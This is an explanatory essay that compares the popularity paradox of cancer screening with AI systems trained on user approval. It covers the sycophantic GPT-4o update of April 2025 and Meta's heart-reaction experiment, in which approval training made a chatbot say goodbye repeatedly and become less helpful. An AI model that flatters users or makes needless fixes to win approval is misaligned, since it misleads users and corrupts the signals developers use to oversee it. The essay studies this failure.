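# When users thank AI systems for help they did not need: approval as a training and evaluation signal

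## What is the popularity paradox, and how could it arise with AI systems?

Doctors first described the popularity paradox in cancer screening. A screening programme finds some tumours that would never have caused trouble. The patients are treated, stay well as they would have anyway, and credit the programme with their survival. The more often this happens, the more popular the programme becomes. AI systems that fix problems for users, warn them or act on their behalf could win approval in the same way.

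Suppose a programmer misreads an unrelated error message and asks an AI assistant to fix a script that already works. The assistant rewrites two functions and says the bug is gone. She runs the new version, it finishes without an error, and she clicks thumbs-up. She never goes back to the old version. The developer's records contain nothing to distinguish her click from those of people whose scripts were broken. A developer that trains or selects its next system on a few million such clicks may get one that makes even more unnecessary repairs.

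Angela Raffle and Muir Gray stated the paradox in their textbook on screening. They wrote that as overdiagnosis and overtreatment do more harm, more people "believe they owe their health, or even their life, to the programme". The book's chapter *What screening does* uses mammography, the X-ray test for breast cancer, as its example, and presents some overdetection as inevitable even in a high-quality programme.

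### Overdiagnosis and false positives

Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a condition that would never have harmed the person. Some tumours, for example, grow very slowly or stop growing. Screening is especially good at finding these because they are present for years, while a fast-growing tumour tends to cause symptoms between screenings. The pathologist is right to call the slow tumour a cancer, whereas in a false positive, the first test flags a healthy person and further tests clear her.

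*Ethical Issues in Population Cancer Screening Programmes*, Campbell's review of the evidence on Ireland's programmes, cites an estimate that 50% to 61% of women who have a mammogram every year for ten years will get a false positive. Follow-up tests can show these women that the alarm was false, but no such test exists for an overdiagnosed woman, because once surgeons remove the tumour, nobody can observe what it would have done.

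*Focusing on overdiagnosis as a driver of too much medicine* (Brodersen, Kramer and colleagues, 2018) points out that doctors can recognise other kinds of medical excess in a single patient. Doctors generally agree, for example, that a patient with low back pain and no neurological signs does not need an MRI of the spine. An overdiagnosed tumour meets every criterion for the diagnosis, so no such rule can identify it. Epidemiologists have to infer overdiagnosis from whole populations. Campbell explains that they look for a rise in early-stage cancer after screening begins, without a matching fall in advanced cancer.

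Overdiagnosis harms patients but looks to them like a benefit. Overdiagnosed patients do well because, by definition, their disease would never have harmed them, and their good results inflate the survival statistics for screening. Whitaker (2026), in *Should the NHS stop screening patients for cancer?*, observes that people with an unsuspected tumour never think of overdiagnosis and conclude that they have been very lucky. He adds that patients whose cancer is found late may assume that screening would have helped them, although aggressive tumours have often spread before any test could find them. Screening is therefore credited both by people who were treated unnecessarily and by people it could not have saved.

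Doctors may be no better placed to notice. Tesser (2023), in *The paradox of popularity in mammography screening and quaternary prevention*, argues that doctors get only encouraging feedback from clinical experience. A false positive ends in good news, and when a needless biopsy comes back clean, the relief hides the fact that it was needless. Severe cases also seem rarer because harmless ones have increased the caseload. Tesser found no studies of what clinicians learn from this experience, so his account is a deduction, though it fits the epidemiology.

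### How often is the gratitude justified?

H. Gilbert Welch and Brittney Frankel of Dartmouth put a number on it in *Likelihood That a Woman With Screen-Detected Breast Cancer Has Had Her "Life Saved"...* (2011). They could not tell which women owed their lives to a mammogram, so they estimated the share from population figures:

share saved = (risk of death without screening − observed risk of death) ÷ risk of having a screen-detected cancer

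Their worked example is a 50-year-old American woman, with risks taken from the National Cancer Institute's software for analysing cancer registries. Yee (2011), in *New study lowers estimate of lives saved by breast screening*, sets out the inputs. Of 100,000 such women, 2,990 develop breast cancer within ten years, and mammography finds 64% of those cancers, or about 1,910. Over twenty years, 990 of the 100,000 die of breast cancer, a figure that already reflects any benefit from screening. If screening cuts the risk of death by 20%, about 1,240 would have died without it (990 ÷ 0.8). Screening would then prevent about 250 deaths, equal to 13% of the 1,910 cancers that mammography finds.

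The answer depends heavily on the assumed 20% cut in mortality. With a 25% cut the share rises to 17%, and with a 5% cut it falls to 3%. Welch and Frankel repeated the calculation for women aged 40, 60 and 70, and every estimate stayed below 25%. The estimates were highest at age 70. MDedge's *Mammography's Role in Saving Lives Deemed Exaggerated* reports that mammography finds only 52% of cancers at that age, so the lives saved are divided among fewer women whose cancer was found by screening. Welch and Frankel urged readers to look at the low end of the range, because the trials behind the higher values were more than 25 years old at the time and treatment had improved since, so a cancer that a woman found herself was less likely to kill her. On that view the true share was probably "well below 10%".

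Yee lists several weak points that they conceded. The method assumes that the underlying amount of breast cancer in the population is stable, that the 64% is accurate, and that the benefit of ten years' screening lasts for another ten. Many of the other 87% of women had a cancer that would have been just as treatable a year or two later, and some die of the disease despite early diagnosis, so it would be a misreading to count them all as overdiagnosed.

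Other researchers think much better of mammography. Campbell collects estimates of how much it reduces breast cancer deaths, which range from an independent British panel's 20% to the International Agency for Research on Cancer's 40% for women aged 50 to 69 who attend. Estimates of overdiagnosis range from the agency's 6.5% of cancers to 30% in a review by Gøtzsche and Jørgensen, with the British panel at 19%. These groups disagree about which trials to trust and, because there is no agreed method for measuring overdiagnosis, about how to count it. Queen Mary, University of London's *Twice as many lives saved than overdiagnosed by breast screening* reports that Stephen Duffy's group concluded that screening prevents two deaths for every woman it overdiagnoses. Some earlier reports had put the figure at six women overdiagnosed for every life saved, and Whitaker gives three.

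The paradox holds even with the figures favourable to screening. With the 40% reduction, Welch and Frankel's formula gives a share saved of about 35%, which is if anything too high, because not every woman in the American figures attended screening. By Duffy's ratio, one in three of the women whom screening either saved or overdiagnosed was overdiagnosed, and by Whitaker's ratio, three in four were. The overdiagnosed women have the same reason to feel grateful as the women who were saved. Whether mammography does more good than harm depends on which of these figures is right, and counting grateful women cannot help to decide that.

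Such a count can even rise when screening gets worse, as a small change to the worked example shows. If a more sensitive scanner found 500 additional harmless tumours per 100,000 women and prevented no additional deaths, the number of women with a screen-detected cancer would rise from 1,910 to 2,410. The number saved would stay at 250, so the share would fall from 13% to about 10%. Yet the programme would have 500 more survivors to recommend it, and a better survival rate. Welch told Yee that people hear the survivors' stories, or know a survivor, and so ask for more screening.

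### The same pattern in an AI assistant

Applying this to AI systems requires a few definitions. An *intervention* is a fix, warning, piece of advice or other action that an AI system supplies, and *abstention* is a system's decision to leave things alone. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same user in the same situation without the intervention. An intervention is *unnecessary* if the user would have fared at least as well without it. An *approval signal* is any sign of user satisfaction that a developer records, such as a rating, a thumbs-up, the acceptance of a suggestion or continued use.

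False positives and overdiagnosis both have counterparts in code. If an assistant reports a nonexistent bug, that is a false positive. If it adds a safeguard against empty files to a script that will never receive one, it has found a real weakness that would never have mattered, which is closer to overdiagnosis. The difference is important in a clinic because routine follow-up tests expose false positives. A software fix may get no follow-up, and then a false positive can stay hidden for as long as an overdiagnosis. The definition of an unnecessary intervention covers both cases.

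A request to repair a script falls into one of four cases. The table assumes that the program still runs after any change the assistant makes.

| Was a fix needed? | What the assistant does | What the user sees | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Changes the code | A fix, then a working program | Approval, with good reason |
| Yes | Leaves the code alone | A program that fails | Complaint |
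| No | Changes the code | A fix, then a working program | Approval, without good reason |
| No | Leaves the code alone | A working program and no fix | Approval, indifference or a second request |

When an assistant rewrites code that already worked, the user sees the same thing as a user whose code had a real bug. But a missed bug is conspicuous, and the user blames the assistant for it, much as Whitaker's late-stage patients regret not being screened. Users therefore rate an assistant lower for doing too little, but may not lower their ratings at all for unnecessary work.

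Reinforcement learning is one way such ratings can shape a system. The system produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward outputs more likely. This process repeats many thousands of times. The algorithm gets no information about the user's welfare except through the reward. If the developer computes the reward from approval signals, training favours whatever earns approval, whether for good reasons or bad.

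In an invented example, users submit 100 scripts, 30 of which have a real bug. A careful assistant repairs those 30 and tells the other 70 users that their code is fine. A busy assistant changes all 100. Suppose that 80% of users click thumbs-up when they get a fix and the program runs, but only 40% do so when they hear that nothing was wrong. The careful assistant collects 24 + 28 = 52 approvals and the busy one collects 80, so training on approval favours the busy one. If 90% of users approve when they hear that their code is fine, the careful assistant collects 24 + 63 = 87 approvals, and the same training favours restraint. Training on approval therefore encourages unneeded help only if users approve of it more than they approve of a correct decision to leave things alone.

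The worry about AI systems then comes down to three claims:

1. Users approve of unnecessary help, and prefer it to well-judged abstention.
2. Their approval enters the training of AI systems, or the product tests by which developers choose between versions.
3. Optimisation, meaning any procedure that adjusts or selects a system for a higher score, then raises the rate of unnecessary help.

Any of these could fail while the others hold. Users might approve of needless help as readily as overdiagnosed patients do, but a developer might collect their thumbs-up clicks without ever training on them. A developer might also combine training on the clicks with automatic checks that penalise needless edits, so unnecessary help might not become more common. The evidence also addresses these separately. Surveys of grateful patients are evidence about whether people approve of needless help, though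 that help came from doctors. Coding benchmarks can count how often a system changes code that already worked, but a high count does not by itself show that approval was the cause. The system could have learned to do this by imitating examples in which somebody always fixes something.

Tesser describes a circle in medicine in which more screening produces more overdiagnosis, which produces more happy survivor stories, which make screening seem more useful and so lead to more of it. That circle works through public opinion and requires doctors and institutions to be persuaded. In an AI system, the training algorithm alone can complete the circle, even if nobody at the company believes the extra repairs were useful.

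The analogy with screening is weakest where users can check what would have happened without the help. A programmer can often keep the old script, run it next to the new one and discover within a minute that it worked all along, whereas a patient cannot relive the same ten years without the operation. This makes many needless edits easy to expose, but a satisfied user has little reason to check, and a rerun covers only the inputs she thinks to try. Users may also accept dozens of suggestions in a week and could come to notice that many of them changed nothing, while few people go through cancer treatment often enough to learn from the comparison. A single mistake usually does far less harm as well, causing some minutes of reading or a new bug rather than surgery and radiotherapy.

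Users cannot compare the results of much of the help an AI assistant gives with what would have happened without it. If it warns a traveller off a mountain road and she stays at home, she will not find out whether the road was safe that day. If it advises someone to confront a colleague and the two of them get on better afterwards, he cannot find out whether they would have done so if he had said nothing.

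## Do people approve of help they did not need, and when do they notice?

Most people whose cancer screening test wrongly suggested they might have cancer are still glad they took it. *Enthusiasm for cancer screening in the United States* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 2004) reports a telephone survey of 500 American adults with no history of cancer (women aged 40 or over and men aged 50 or over). About 190 of them (38%) had had at least one false positive. More than 40% of that group called the experience "very scary" or the "scariest time of my life", yet 98% were glad they had had the test.

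These people knew that the alarm had been false, so ignorance cannot explain their answer. They may have been judging the decision rather than its result, as a homeowner whose house never burns down can still be glad she bought insurance. A test can be worth taking given the odds even if it does nothing for most people who take it, so the 98% figure does not prove that anybody was mistaken. But it does show that people can still approve of an intervention after learning that it achieved nothing, and a developer who records only approval cannot distinguish this from gratitude for a real benefit. The survey also had no comparison group of people who had skipped a test on good advice, who might have been just as content.

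Researchers cannot ask overdiagnosed patients the same question, because nobody knows who they are. Schwartz and colleagues asked about a hypothetical case instead. Fifty-six percent of respondents said they would want to be tested for a cancer that grew so slowly it would never cause problems even if untreated, and two thirds would want to know about a cancer for which nothing could be done.

Advertising might have produced Americans' enthusiasm for cancer screening. Waller, Osborne and Wardle (2014), in *Enthusiasm for cancer screening in Great Britain*, expected less enthusiasm in Britain, where companies seldom market tests to the public and the press had recently debated the harms of mammography. Interviewers visited 2,024 people aged 50 to 80 in 2012 (1,895 after weighting). Of these, 89% said that screening is almost always a good idea, compared with 87% in the American survey. Only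 1.6% thought they had had too many tests, while 27% thought they had had too few. Respondents were evenly split on testing for harmless slow-growing cancers, with 45% wanting a test and 46% not. The research agency could not supply a response rate, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

Better information does not seem to have reduced this enthusiasm. From 2013 the National Health Service gave people more detail about the harms of screening, including figures on overdiagnosis in its breast screening leaflets. In December 2024, Dannhauser, Usher-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving attitudes towards cancer screening*, repeated the British questions with about 600 adults from a paid online panel. More people had heard of slow-growing cancers, yet 75% wanted a test for them. Unlike the 2012 survey, the sample included younger adults, but age does not explain the difference. Among people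 in their sixties who answered yes or no, 74% wanted the test, and the share was higher among those in their fifties and those aged 70 or over. The equivalent figure in 2012 for ages 50 to 80 was about half. The online panel was unusually well educated, so some of the change may come from who took part.

A person can want to know about a harmless tumour without wanting surgery for it, and Waller and colleagues suggest that people value knowledge of their health for its own sake. If so, a test that changes nothing may still give them something they want. They also seem willing to accept false alarms to get it. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes a European survey of 1,018 women in which more than 60% would accept a 20% false-positive rate in return for a 3% chance of detecting cancer.

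### Ratings of doctors who prescribe antibiotics

Telemedicine services, like software companies, collect ratings of particular encounters, whereas surveys about screening record general attitudes. Doctors on these services often treat coughs and colds. Most of these infections are viral, and antibiotics do not work against viruses, so many antibiotic prescriptions for them are unnecessary.

*Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction* (Martinez, Rood and colleagues, 2018) compared ratings on one American platform. According to HealthExec, a trade publication, the data covered 8,437 consultations with 85 doctors between January 2013 and August 2016. The doctors prescribed an antibiotic in 66.1% of consultations, another drug in 15.5% and nothing in 18.3%. Patients who got an antibiotic were more satisfied, but some of them may have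 had an infection that called for one, and so had good reason to be pleased.

Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, included only visits for upper respiratory infections and bronchitis, for which they say antibiotics are never indicated. They excluded patients with any other condition that might justify antibiotics. This left 47,695 visits that patients had rated between May 2021 and April 2022.

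| What the clinician prescribed | Rated visits | Five stars | One star |
|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic | 7,074 | 97.7% | 0.1% |
| Another drug only | 29,654 | 95.6% | 0.4% |
| Nothing | 10,967 | 92.4% | 2.4% |

Kambam and colleagues then adjusted for diagnosis, visit length and several patient and clinician characteristics. The odds of a five-star rating (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) were 2.56 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription, and 1.55 times as high with another drug. The other drugs were mostly treatments such as cough suppressants and nasal sprays, which may have brought some relief, so the patients who received them were not necessarily rewarding needless treatment.

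Patients gave their rating in the app immediately after the visit, before they could know how the illness would go, let alone how it would have gone without the drug. The rating could reflect how the clinician treated them and what they hoped the prescription would do, but not whether the prescription worked.

Kambam and colleagues doubt that the gap between the groups is meaningful, because more than 92% of patients in every group gave five stars. That is the right way for a clinic to read the figures, since its staff can refuse antibiotics and still get high ratings. But the gap looks larger among the lower ratings. Of the patients who left with nothing, 7.6% gave fewer than five stars, against 2.3% of those who got an antibiotic, and one-star ratings were about 17 times as common. A person looking at a handful of ratings would never notice this difference, but it would show up in an average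 of tens of thousands.

Neither study assigned prescriptions at random, so something other than the drug may have raised the ratings. Clinicians who prescribe freely may also be more agreeable. Half of the patients who got an antibiotic were diagnosed with bronchitis, compared with 5% of those who got nothing. Bronchitis patients gave higher ratings in general, perhaps because a more serious diagnosis confirmed that they were right to seek help. Kambam and colleagues could adjust for the diagnosis, but they had no record of what patients hoped for at the start of the visit.

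Patients' hopes for antibiotics may affect their satisfaction more than the drugs themselves. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of outpatients with acute cough in several countries, found 95% of patients satisfied and no overall difference between those who got antibiotics and those who did not. But patients who had hoped for antibiotics were less satisfied if they left without them. A review, *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, also reports lower satisfaction among patients who expected antibiotics and did not get them, and in practices that prescribe few. It reports high satisfaction among patients who received information and reassurance.

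On this evidence, patients like to get what they came for rather than needless treatment in general, and a good explanation can partly take its place. The clinicians in Kambam and colleagues' study had been trained to explain why an antibiotic would not help. They prescribed antibiotics for upper respiratory infections at a rate almost 75% below published telehealth rates, and their ratings were higher than those in earlier studies. But only 23% of visits ended without a prescription of any kind.

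A programmer who asks an AI assistant to repair a script is much like the patient who hopes for antibiotics, because both have already decided that something is wrong. Someone who gets an unrequested pop-up suggestion was not hoping for help. The antibiotic studies therefore apply more to assistants that answer requests than to those that interrupt.

### Satisfaction, spending and mortality

A rating given minutes after a consultation cannot reflect its consequences. Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) followed patients for longer in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, using a national American survey that interviews the same people over two years. Their sample was 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year. Respondents said how often doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time, and rated all their care from 0 to 10. Fenton and colleagues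 combined the answers, divided people into four groups by satisfaction in the first year, and compared the care they received in the second.

Care for the most satisfied quarter of participants later cost 8.8% more than care for the least satisfied quarter, and their spending on prescription drugs was 9.1% higher. Their odds of a hospital admission were 12% higher, although they were slightly less likely to visit an emergency department. The researchers also had death records for 36,428 participants, covering an average of 3.9 years. Among these participants, the most satisfied group had a 26% higher risk of death (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%).

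Fenton and colleagues raise the possibility that agreeable doctors may give patients tests and treatments they do not need, and that these sometimes kill. They cite earlier research in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute back pain. Their own data cannot establish this explanation, because they did not measure which care was unnecessary. Patients also reported their satisfaction before the spending, so they were not expressing thanks for the treatment that the study counted.

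The most obvious alternative explanation is illness. Sick people depend on their doctors, may feel closer to them, use more care and die sooner. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for chronic diseases, self-rated health, earlier spending and many other factors. They also note that satisfied patients reported better health than dissatisfied ones. When they excluded people with both poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases, the excess risk of death rose to 44%. It should have fallen if those patients had been causing it. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but a short list of diagnoses shows little about how severe each one is. Some people may also tend both to praise doctors and to accept whatever treatment they offer.

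Critics replied that other studies had found better outcomes among satisfied patients, including fewer deaths in hospital, according to an account archived by the Primary Care Collaborative (PCC). Several of the original researchers later returned to the question with survey data up to 2015. In *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019) acknowledged that the first study had included few deaths, which made its estimates imprecise, and that critics had faulted its adjustment for illness. The mortality result is too fragile to show that pleasing patients kills them. The study better supports the weaker claim that high satisfaction does not guarantee good results.

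### Approval of AI conversations

There is less direct evidence about AI systems. The closest is from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. An automated classifier rated each conversation for the severity of its "disempowerment potential", the risk that users come away with false beliefs, adopt value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's theory that his neighbours are plotting against him, or write all of a user's romantic messages.

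Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline, for all three kinds of risk. Sharma and colleagues suggest that users' short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, although they allow that people may simply like to defer.

The study did not measure unnecessary help. A script for a difficult message might be high-risk by its definition and still be something the user needed, while a superfluous edit to a spreadsheet carries no such risk. Users also chose whether to rate their conversations, and those who did may differ from those who did not. The result adds to the medical evidence a case in which users of an AI system gave above-average approval to conversations that were risky by an independent standard. A direct test of the first claim would need both a rating and a measured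 benefit for the same piece of help. Users' estimates of the benefit would be a poor substitute for measuring it, since experienced developers have misjudged even whether an AI tool made them faster.

### Why the comparison is hard to supply

Many AI interventions, like surgery on a tumour, destroy the evidence that would have shown whether they were needed. If a security assistant deletes an email attachment as a threat, the user can no longer open it and see that it was an ordinary invoice.

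The missing evidence can also lead people to dismiss help they needed. Someone who changes a password after a warning and then has no break-in may decide that the warning was unnecessary. Users can therefore err in both directions, so their opinion of a warning they followed is weak evidence of whether they needed it.

Many problems also go away by themselves. A cold clears up, a website comes back after an outage, and a quarrel between colleagues blows over. People then credit whatever they did just beforehand, but a recovery can be weak evidence that a remedy works. Suppose that 90% of people with some complaint recover within a fortnight untreated, and that a remedy, if it works, would raise this to 99%. Someone who thinks the remedy is as likely to work as not takes it and recovers. Her recovery was only 1.1 times as likely if the remedy works as if it doesn't (0.99 ÷ 0.90), so her confidence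 should rise from 50% to about 52%. Ten recoveries in a row should raise it only to about 72%. If just 10% of people recovered untreated, and a working remedy still raised this to 99%, a single recovery would justify about 91% confidence.

Timing makes matters worse. People tend to ask for help when things are at their worst, and an unusually bad state is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens whenever a measurement combines a stable level with temporary ups and downs, because an extreme reading probably contains a large temporary part that will not repeat. In the simplest model, the expected next reading is

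usual level + r × (present reading − usual level)

where r is the correlation between one reading and the next. Take a man whose back pain averages 5 on a ten-point scale, with a correlation of 0.4 between one week and the next. He asks an assistant for exercises in a week when the pain reaches 8. His expected score a week later is 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.2, an improvement of 1.8 points if he does nothing. If he does the exercises and improves by 1.8 points, he will probably recommend them.

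The same arithmetic applies to software that acts unprompted. An AI agent might restart a company's server whenever response times jump. Because it acts only at peaks, response times will usually fall after a restart, even if restarting makes no difference. An engineer reading the agent's log will see many apparent successes, and a longer log will not help her tell whether the restarts work unless it includes peaks at which the agent did nothing.

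### When people do notice

The *discovery rate* is the share of unnecessary interventions that users later recognise as unnecessary. It is high for some kinds of warning, and people often stop heeding them, which the popularity paradox would not predict.

Researchers on weather warnings use the term "cry-wolf effect" for people's tendency to discount warnings after false alarms. Residents who take shelter from a tornado can see afterwards whether one came, so they can count the false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. This is probably because residents had learned to discount warnings, although the study compared areas and could not show what each person thought.

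Hospitals have a similar problem, known as alert fatigue. Prescribing software interrupts a doctor to warn that two drugs may interact or that a dose looks high. The doctor often dismisses the alert because of something the software does not take into account, for example that the patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies of such dismissals and found that clinicians override a large share of alerts. Each override is a recorded sign of disapproval, and a developer who trained on overrides would get a system that interrupts less. However, an override does not prove that the alert was unnecessary, since a tired doctor can also dismiss one that mattered.

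These cases are exceptions to the paradox, but people do not always disapprove when they discover that they did not need the help. The Americans in the 2004 survey knew that their results had been false alarms and were still glad they had been tested. *How do women experience a false-positive test result from breast screening?*, a review of interview studies, links some women's intention to return for screening to new worries about their risk after the false alarm and lingering doubts about the all-clear. Approval also does not rule out harm. Two European studies in the review of women's preferences found worse psychological effects three years after a false positive than after a normal result, though an American study found that the added anxiety had gone within a year.

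Several differences could explain why patients forgive false positives while doctors ignore drug alerts. A false positive is rare for any one patient and ends in relief that she does not have a fatal disease. Drug alerts may come many times a day, and they interrupt other work and bring no relief. If these are the reasons, an AI assistant that occasionally raises a frightening possibility about a user's health will keep her approval after false alarms more easily than one that keeps flagging trivial faults in her code.

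The effect of discovery on average approval is easy to write down. Let *d* be the share of users who recognise an unneeded fix as unneeded before they rate it, *a* the approval rate among those who do not notice, and *b* the approval rate among those who do. Average approval for the unneeded fix is then

(1 − *d*) × *a* + *d* × *b*

In the invented example of the 100 scripts, 80% of users approved when they got a fix and 40% when they heard that their code was fine. Suppose only 10% approve of a fix they know to be needless. The unneeded fix gets more approval than the honest answer until the discovery rate, *d*, reaches (80 − 40) ÷ (80 − 10), or about 57%. If the assistant explained itself well enough for 70% to approve of the honest answer, that threshold would fall to about 14%. If users who noticed were as forgiving as the people in the 2004 survey, the unneeded fix would get more approval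 at any discovery rate.

A user's discovery that help was unnecessary matters here only if it reaches the developer's records. If a programmer clicks thumbs-up on Monday and finds on Friday that the fix was unnecessary, she raises the discovery rate, but the records still show her approval unless she goes back and changes it.

### Interventions by discovery rate

Users can recognise some AI interventions as unnecessary much more easily than others. The ranking below is based on what the user can observe and when, not on measured rates. Measuring those rates would require an independent judgment of which interventions were unnecessary.

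| Discovery rate | Example | How the user could find out | What approval signals can capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | An autocomplete suggestion that a programmer rejects | She reads it before it changes anything | The rejection, at once |
| Middling | Redundant code, such as a second check for an error that the program already catches | She reviews the code, or removes the check and reruns the tests | Approval at first, perhaps a deletion later |
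| Low | Precautionary health advice, such as giving up a food to prevent headaches | She alternates periods with and without the food and keeps a record | Approval whenever the headaches ease |

Developers of autocomplete tools can quickly and easily see whether a programmer accepts each suggestion. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of whether she needed the help, because she may reject a suggestion that was needed but badly written, or accept one that saved her no time. But she knows what she was about to type, so she has a rough idea of what she would have written without the suggestion.

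Redundant code remains available to inspect, but whether anyone notices it depends on how carefully they look. A professional team that reviews every change may catch a duplicate check the same day, while a beginner may keep it for years and think it is good practice. The person who deletes it is often a colleague who never rated the assistant, so the original approval may never be revised.

Precautionary health advice combines all the obstacles. A user asks about her headaches during a bad spell, headaches usually ease without treatment, and if she follows the advice, she can't see how she would have done without it. Some health advice ranks higher. If an assistant tells a man to have a mole examined and the dermatologist finds it harmless, he learns within weeks that the visit was unnecessary, though he may well be glad he went.

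## How do user ratings and usage data enter training and product tests?

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, have all described how they use approval signals. During training, developers can turn these signals into reward. Because users rate very few answers and reinforcement learning requires a score for each one, developers often train a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts how users would react to an answer, and use its predictions as the reward. Before a launch, developers can also run an *A/B test*, which gives a new version to randomly chosen users and compares their responses with those of users who still have the old one.

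### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

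OpenAI gave a longer explanation a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It computes the reward for its models from many sources, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considered these clicks useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

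That explanation does not establish how much the thumbs data contributed to the problem. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report a simpler diagnosis from teams at the company, which examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data, which would have tested this directly.

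User approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to launch the update. The company's A/B tests compare thumbs ratings, users' choices between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the trial users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

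Users probably did like the new version, as the A/B test indicated. But OpenAI had partly trained the model to be liked, so testing whether people liked it was a poor way to find out what the training had done wrong. An A/B test judged by approval can't detect problems that don't lower approval. In the invented example of the 100 scripts, such a test would favour the busy assistant, and a larger test would only make the developer more confident in choosing it. Random assignment could expose the needless repairs if the developer measured something other than approval, or withheld repairs at random.

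The documented fault in OpenAI's update was sycophancy. Nothing in these accounts indicates that the update also made ChatGPT repair working code more often or issue more needless warnings. The episode is good evidence for the second of the three claims, that approval enters both training and product tests, but only indirect evidence about unneeded help.

Needless repairs would also have been harder to catch than flattery, because users could see flattery on the screen and post examples of it within hours. Even flattery can go uncorrected for some time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the last couple of updates too sycophantic, and that these included the late-March version the company restored.

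### Meta's heart reactions

Meta has published an experiment in which model versions differed only in the weight given to user approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured approval by the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the company's chatbot. They chose it partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a heart. About one message in a thousand gets one, but they included extra examples so that messages with hearts made up 10% of the million used for training.

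They then trained three versions of a chatbot. The training reward for all three gave the same weights to helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), both based on the judgments of paid annotators. The versions differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
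|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The rise in "bye" came from a pattern in the original data. Users often gave a heart to close a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. After training, the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with a follow-up question, such as an offer of further help, about half as often as the baseline.

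This is clear evidence that optimising for approval can change how often a system does something for reasons unrelated to users' needs. Here it made the chatbot end conversations sooner, and the answers did not get longer, so training on approval does not necessarily make a system do more. It increases whatever tended to accompany approval in the data, which was a farewell for this chatbot and might be an edit for a coding assistant.

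The experiment's handling of refusals is a closer parallel to the worry about abstention. The reward model for hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly when a chatbot declines a request. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Refusing a request is different from telling a user that her code is fine, since a user who is refused may still want what the chatbot withheld. But both responses leave her without what she asked for, and a safety reward would not offset a low score for the honest answer about her code.

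Han and colleagues also suggest using the reward model to screen new chatbots before release. Across ten earlier versions that had not been trained to earn heart reactions, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions when real users tried those versions. But the model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and they advise combining it with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

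Most answers get no reaction, and that silence is hard to interpret. Suppose 500 of 1,000 users are delighted with an answer, but only one of them taps the heart. A reward model trained on those records would treat the other 499 the same as the 500 who were not delighted. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) addresses this by modeling each reaction as depending on both whether the user liked the answer and whether she bothered to react, with the aim of recovering the preferences of users who stayed silent. That would give a developer a better estimate of what users like, but if they like unnecessary repairs, it would also reward those repairs more reliably.

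### Why another Meta team kept thumbs out of direct training

A second group at Meta decided against using such signals as a direct reward. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, give a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write a comment. They concluded that these predictive models were too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning.

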